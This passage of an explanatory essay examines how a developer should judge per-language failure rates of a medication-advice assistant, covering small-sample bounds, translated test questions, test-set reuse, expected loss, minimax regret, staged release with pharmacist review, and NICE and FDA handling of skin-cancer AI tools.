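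Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, accept this limit and instead test whether any sizeable subgroup falls below a performance threshold. They tried the method on a system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. Their auditor used each result to focus on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the fault lay exposed it after testing 15 to 25 cases. But weak auditors often passed a faulty system, so a clean audit is reassuring only if the auditor searched well.

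If the developer deliberately oversamples some questions, the failure rate needs correcting. Suppose half of 100 new Bengali questions concern drug interactions, though these make up a tenth of real use:

| Type of question | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% |
| Everything else | 2 of 50 | 4% | 90% |

The raw failure rate is 12%, but the rate in real use is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%. This weighted rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 100 questions give about the same precision as 81 drawn at random. The Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to a weighted rate, so the gate needs a method for stratified samples. The 20% failure rate on interactions also deserves attention, whatever the average is.

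### Synthetic and translated questions

A developer with too few Quechua questions could translate the 1,200 English ones or have a language model write new ones. Either method would produce a narrow interval for the failure rate on translated or generated questions, which may differ from the rate on questions Quechua speakers ask. They may ask about different medicines, use local names for illnesses or mix in Spanish, and a translator working from English would leave most of this out.

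Adding more translated questions does not reduce the error that arises when they are easier than real ones. Suppose the assistant fails 15% of real Quechua questions but only 5% of translated ones. It would pass a test of 179 translated questions 81% of the time, and a test of 1,000 almost always.

Generated questions are also often variations on a few originals. If a model rewrites each of the 12 Quechua questions ten ways, and results on rewrites of the same question agree as closely as repeated runs do (an intraclass correlation of 0.75), the 120 questions provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

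Translated questions are still useful for finding faults. A dangerous answer to a plausible translated question is a real defect, even though we don't know how often users would encounter it. Matched translations also help isolate the effect of language, as in the comparison of English and Hausa health questions. Before using translated questions to support a pass, the developer would have to show that failure rates are similar on translated and real Quechua questions, which itself requires many real questions. Until then, synthetic cases belong in a separate row of the results.

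### How a test set wears out

Collecting new questions for every release candidate is expensive, so developers reuse old ones. If engineers see the failed Yoruba question, correct that answer and rerun the same 40, the assistant gets a perfect score and passes, even though its failure rate on other Yoruba questions may not have changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that a test set can never be fully reliable again once information about it has reached the people building the model.

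Reusing test cases can lead to false approvals even when nobody sees the questions. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a prediction model on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so no change was acceptable. Each test had a 10% limit on false approvals, but the developer approved at least one inferior version in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

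One remedy starts by telling the developer only whether each version was approved. Each new version can then depend on the test data only through the earlier yes-or-no decisions, and a correction can cover every possible sequence of those decisions. Ten candidates have 1,023 possible sequences. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among them would mean that a version needs 95 correct answers out of 95 to pass at the 10% threshold, instead of 29 out of 29.

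Feng, Pennello and colleagues propose less wasteful corrections that reuse the error allowance after each approval. Two of these procedures also exploit the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, the procedures approved between 4.5 and 5.5 changes on average, compared with two under the equal division. The medication developer's case is even simpler if testing ends at the first pass. Every earlier candidate must then have been refused, so ten candidates need a correction for ten tests, and passing takes 51 correct answers with no errors.

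None of these corrections works once engineers have read the failed answers, which they usually must do to fix the assistant. The 150 Polish questions are therefore now development data, and the repaired assistant needs a new Polish test. Replacement questions are hardest to find for Quechua, so for as long as possible the developer should keep the Quechua questions hidden from engineers and tell them only whether the assistant passed.

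## Deciding when no more data can be had

Suppose every language except Quechua has passed. The developer still has only twelve correct answers in Quechua, and will get more real questions only once Quechua speakers use the assistant. The verdict is still "insufficient evidence", and somebody has to decide what happens to Quechua speakers.

| Decision | What Quechua speakers get | What it costs them |
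|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole release | No assistant, like everyone else | A delay that everyone shares |
| Exclude Quechua | No assistant, while others have one | The benefit, and the chance of new evidence |
| Release in stages, with monitoring | Access for some, or answers that a pharmacist checks | Early users bear the risk, or wait longer |
| Release with a disclosed limitation | Full access and a warning | The whole risk, which they must judge themselves |
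| Grant a signed, time-limited exception | Access until a set date | The risk until then, and perhaps losing the service afterwards |

Holding the whole release makes more than 99% of users wait for Quechua, which accounts for 0.7% of the questions. It also gives the developer a reason to drop Quechua support to pass the gate.

Excluding Quechua is easy for the developer and looks cautious, but it protects Quechua speakers only if whatever they use instead is better. It also stops the developer from collecting new questions in Quechua. If the assistant still answers questions typed in Quechua, the developer has in effect released it in that language without monitoring.

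A warning helps people who can check the answer elsewhere, but it doesn't lower the failure rate. It should give the facts in Quechua ("pharmacists have checked 12 answers in Quechua"), with a spoken version for people who don't read the language.

### Expected loss

The expected loss of a decision is the cost of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. To compare releasing with withholding, the developer has to put numbers on the costs. These are invented:

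- A bad answer costs 100 units.
- Without the assistant, a Quechua speaker asks a relative to read the Spanish leaflet. This leads to equally bad advice 4% of the time.
- Asking the relative also costs 6 units in delay and effort.

Withholding the assistant therefore costs 4 × 100 + 100 × 6 = 1,000 units per 100 questions. Releasing it costs 100 units for each bad answer, so the two decisions are equal at a failure rate of 10%. In general, releasing is better if

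expected failure rate < failure rate of the alternative + cost of delay / cost of a bad answer

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives a threshold for medical treatment in the same way, as the probability of disease at which aggressive treatment and surveillance are equally good for the patient. To choose between them, a doctor only needs to know whether the patient's probability of disease is above or below the threshold.

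The expected failure rate after twelve correct answers depends on the prior:

| Prior | Expected failure rate | Loss per 100 questions if released | Ratio of harm to delay at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Quechua answers only | 7.1% | 714 | 32 |
| Sceptical, with an even chance that Quechua is like Polish | 6.0% | 600 | 50 |
| Pooled with all five other languages | 5.0% | 500 | 100 |

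With the stated costs, a bad answer is about 17 times as bad as a delay, and releasing has the lower expected loss under all three priors. With the flat prior, withholding has the lower expected loss if a bad answer is more than 32 times as bad as a delay. But anyone who thinks the right ratio is 50 should also object to the 10% threshold, because the break-even failure rate at that ratio is 6%.

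The alternative available to users matters as much as the ratio. If Quechua speakers could immediately reach a pharmacist by phone who gave bad advice in 2% of calls, the loss from withholding would be only 200 units, and withholding would be the better choice under every prior in the table.

### What more data would be worth

The value of information is the expected loss that a better-informed decision would avoid. Suppose the developer could postpone the Quechua launch and commission 17 more questions, for a total of 29. With the flat prior, there is a 17% chance of three or more failures among the 17, which would raise the expected failure rate above 10% and change the decision to withholding.

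Averaged over all possible results, the 17 questions would save about 1.0 unit for every question that Quechua speakers later ask, which is equivalent to avoiding ten bad answers per 1,000 questions. Knowing the true failure rate exactly would save 1.6 units, so the 17 questions provide more than 60% of the value of perfect knowledge.

Waiting also leaves people using the alternative, which is worse by 2.9 units per question. Ignoring grading costs, the wait is worthwhile only if the assistant then stays in use for nearly three times as long as the delay. A one-month delay easily meets that condition, but a delay of several years might not.

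### Minimax regret

Both calculations need a prior, but minimax regret does not. A decision's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best decision for the true failure rate. The minimax-regret choice has the smallest worst-case regret.

Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, choose a sample large enough to keep the average regret over repeated trials below a tolerable amount, whatever the truth is. Suppose the medication developer released a language whenever its observed failure rate was below 10%. In the worst case, the average regret would be equivalent to 2.7 bad answers per 100 questions with 12 test questions, and 0.9 with 40.

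Samples chosen to limit regret can be much smaller than conventional ones. Manski describes a trial that assigned 1,939 melanoma patients to lymph node surgery or observation. Its planners had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is an expected loss of 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculate that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that amount. However, *How Much to Experiment?* (2026), which studies experiments that end with a wider roll-out, finds that minimax regret gives no useful guidance on sample size unless the experimenter can put strong enough bounds on the size of the effect.

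Minimax regret can also lead to strange decisions once the results are known. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example in which one treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients and another in 99 of 100. The standard minimax-regret rule for such a trial chooses the first treatment, because its successes exceed half its patients by 50, compared with 49 for the second. In data from an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, Lim and Park found 18 small subgroups in which this rule withheld a treatment that a one-sided test favoured, two at the 5% level and the rest at 10%.

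They prefer an "as-if" version, which considers only the possibilities inside a confidence interval. When the interval is symmetric around the estimate, the rule is to adopt a policy whenever its estimated effect is positive. Lim and Park prove that the as-if rule adopts a policy whenever a one-sided significance test would. It also adopts policies whose results are promising but not significant.

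The exact intervals for failure rates are not symmetric, so the medication developer has to work out both regrets. With the original test results and the costs above, they are equivalent to these numbers of bad answers per 100 questions:

| Language | Interval | Worst regret if released | Worst regret if withheld | As-if choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 2.9% to 12.7% | 2.7 | 7.1 | Release |
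| Yoruba | 0.1% to 11.3% | 1.3 | 9.9 | Release |
| Quechua | 0.0% to 22.1% | 12.1 | 10.0 | Withhold |

Quechua comes out differently here than under expected loss, but only just. Fourteen correct answers instead of twelve would reverse the choice.

Good assistants pass much more often under the as-if rule than under the gate. On 40 questions the rule allows two failures instead of none, so an assistant that truly fails 5% of the time passes 68% of tests instead of 13%. But one that fails 10% of the time also passes 22% of tests instead of 1.5%. Under regret theory this error is harmless, because an assistant that fails 10% of the time is exactly as good as the alternative.

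### Why keep a strict error limit?

Manski objects that the usual 5% limit has no basis in patients' welfare. It allows far more errors of one kind than the other and ignores how much harm each error does. It also favours existing practice, even when that practice is poor. An early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19 illustrates the objection. In the treated group, 19 of 99 patients died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 under standard care. The investigators reported no benefit because the difference was not significant, even though no good standard treatment existed at the time.

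The objection applies to Quechua speakers, whose current alternative is a relative with a leaflet. But the COVID-19 example helps Manski's side less than it seems to, because the promising difference was probably noise. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

The best argument for a strict limit is that outsiders can check it by recomputing the bound from the threshold, the number of cases and the number of failures. Nobody can check that a delay amounts to a loss of 6 units. The developer chooses that number and also profits from the release, and a modest change to the number can change the decision. With the flat prior, a developer who privately believes the ratio of harm to delay is 40 should withhold the assistant, but can justify a release by reporting 30.

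A team should use the error limit to decide which groups pass. It can then use expected loss to help decide what to do about a group with no verdict, provided that someone who does not profit from the release assigns the losses before the test, preferably with people from the group. The record should state the ratio of losses at which the choice changes, so that readers can substitute their own.

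### Evidence about how the system works

When no more outcome data can be collected, the developer can still examine how the assistant produces its answers. In the simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, an audit detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a group had 5 relevant cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group as unresolved when it has too few cases for an audit to detect such gaps reliably. If someone suspects harm in such a group, it recommends examining the structure of the decision procedure, the features the system uses, the causal path from group membership to the outcome, and documented practice.

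For Quechua, engineers could ask:

- Does the assistant answer in Quechua directly, or translate the question into Spanish and the answer back?
- Does its drug glossary include the names that Quechua speakers use for medicines and illnesses?
- Do doses come from a table that all languages share, or does the model write them afresh each time?
- Did the fault behind the Polish failures lie in a component that Quechua also uses?

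This evidence is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. A missing glossary is a good reason to hold back the Quechua release even after twelve correct answers. If doses come from a shared table that has worked in five languages, one dangerous kind of error is less likely, but the assistant could still misunderstand the question. Inspection cannot estimate the failure rate, so it may justify a staged release but not a pass.

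### Releasing in stages

A staged release produces the missing evidence, at some risk to the first users. If a Quechua-speaking pharmacist reviews answers after users receive them, the developer can run the betting test in reverse. The developer then bets on a failure rate of 15% against the 5% target, and pauses the release when the e-value reaches 20.

In practice, this means pausing if 4 of the first 16 answers are bad, or 5 of the first 27, or 6 of the first 38. An assistant that meets the 5% target has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering a pause. If the true failure rate is 15%, the averages are:

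| Evidence required before pausing | Reviewed answers | Bad answers, if the pharmacist reviews all | Bad answers, if the pharmacist reviews one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% is much more plausible than the 5% target | about 50 | 7 | 37 |
| 15% is much more plausible than the 10% threshold | about 260 | 39 | 190 |

Relying on relatives would have produced about 2 bad outcomes over 50 questions and 10 over 260. Pausing after 50 questions therefore limits the extra harm to about 5 bad answers, whereas waiting until 260 for proof that the assistant breaches the threshold would allow almost 30. The developer should pause on the weaker evidence, but treat the pause as a reason to investigate rather than a fail, because an assistant with a true rate of 8% could also trigger it.

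The pharmacist could also review each answer before the user sees it, which prevents most of the harm but makes people wait. This is practical for a language with few users, because checking every Quechua answer takes less work than checking one answer in a hundred across all languages. User complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who receives a wrong dose usually cannot tell.

Some theoretical work supports releasing to only part of a group. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022) show that if large regrets count more than proportionally, the best rule can be to treat a fraction of the population that depends on the strength of the evidence.

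### Two skin cancer tools

Regulators have already faced this choice with AI for skin cancer. NICE, which advises England's health service (the NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, covered software called DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). DERM examines photographs of suspicious skin lesions. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images.

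According to NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, the evidence came mostly from people with white skin. One of the main studies included nobody with black skin, and in another, 1% of participants had black skin. The developer's recent data showed no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but these patients made up only around 3% of all data collected.

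According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee first recommended more research but later settled on "use and learn". The NHS may use DERM for three years while its developer, Skin Analytics, gathers evidence. A health professional should also review the lesions of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, hospitals can start with a human review and drop it once they are confident in the process.

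This seems better for the small group than exclusion, because its members get the technology and a safeguard, and their cases add to the evidence. But at two NHS trusts, human reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions that a patient could leave the urgent pathway. If that holds for people with darker skin, the safeguard will send many more of them to urgent appointments, most for lesions that are not cancer. The human check may also be less reliable for them, because Skin Analytics says health professionals are less accurate on darker skin.

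Three years may not be enough to settle the question. Showing that DERM misses fewer than 5% of cancers in a group requires at least 59 cancers in that group, with none missed. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, so collecting 59 cancers from these groups would require at least 11,800 cancers overall. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so that would take roughly 200,000 referrals. By comparison, the developer's NHS data from April 2020 to November 2023 covered 85,955 lesions.

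The safeguard is also not binding. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that NICE's measures are guidance for them to consider locally, and that taking part in evidence collection is voluntary. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

NICE also recorded an exclusion under which patients still receive care. DERM is unsuitable for lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common among people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so patients with these lesions typically go straight to a dermatologist. Excluding Quechua speakers would do similarly little harm if the developer paid for a pharmacist to answer their questions.

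The US regulator made a related choice in January 2024 when it authorised DermaSensor, a device that analyses the optical properties of a lesion. The FDA (2024) decision limits the device to a second check by doctors without specialist training in skin cancer. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that the manufacturer must also test the device further after launch in patients who represent the US population, including groups with limited representation. This testing eventually produces evidence, but unlike human review, it does not protect anyone in the meantime.

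### An exception that expires

A developer may still decide to release Quechua without a pass. Lim and Park observe that decision makers often depart from a rule once they see the results, even one they announced publicly. The plan should therefore specify in advance who may grant an exception and on what terms.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) is a useful model. It lists accuracy in people with black or brown skin as essential evidence, so the committee cannot recommend DERM for routine use without it. NICE checks after six months that agreements to collect the data are in place, then checks progress every year. The developer must report new safety concerns and any substantial risk to the data collection. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or seem unlikely to answer the question.

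For Quechua, the exception might read:

> The assistant has answered all 12 Quechua questions correctly. Its failure rate could still be as high as 22.1%, so Quechua has not passed. We are releasing the assistant in Quechua for six months because the current alternative is slow and sometimes wrong. A pharmacist will check every answer before the user sees it. We will pause if 4 of the first 16 answers are bad, or if bad answers reach the later limits in the plan. The clinical safety lead, who does not report to the product team, approved this exception. If Quechua has not passed by the end date, the service will close and users will get the number of a Quechua-speaking pharmacist.

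The last sentence matters because people may have come to rely on the assistant by then, and closing it without a replacement would harm them. The exception should also rule out renewal on the same evidence. If the developer can extend it every six months based on the same twelve answers, Quechua has in effect been released permanently without passing the gate.
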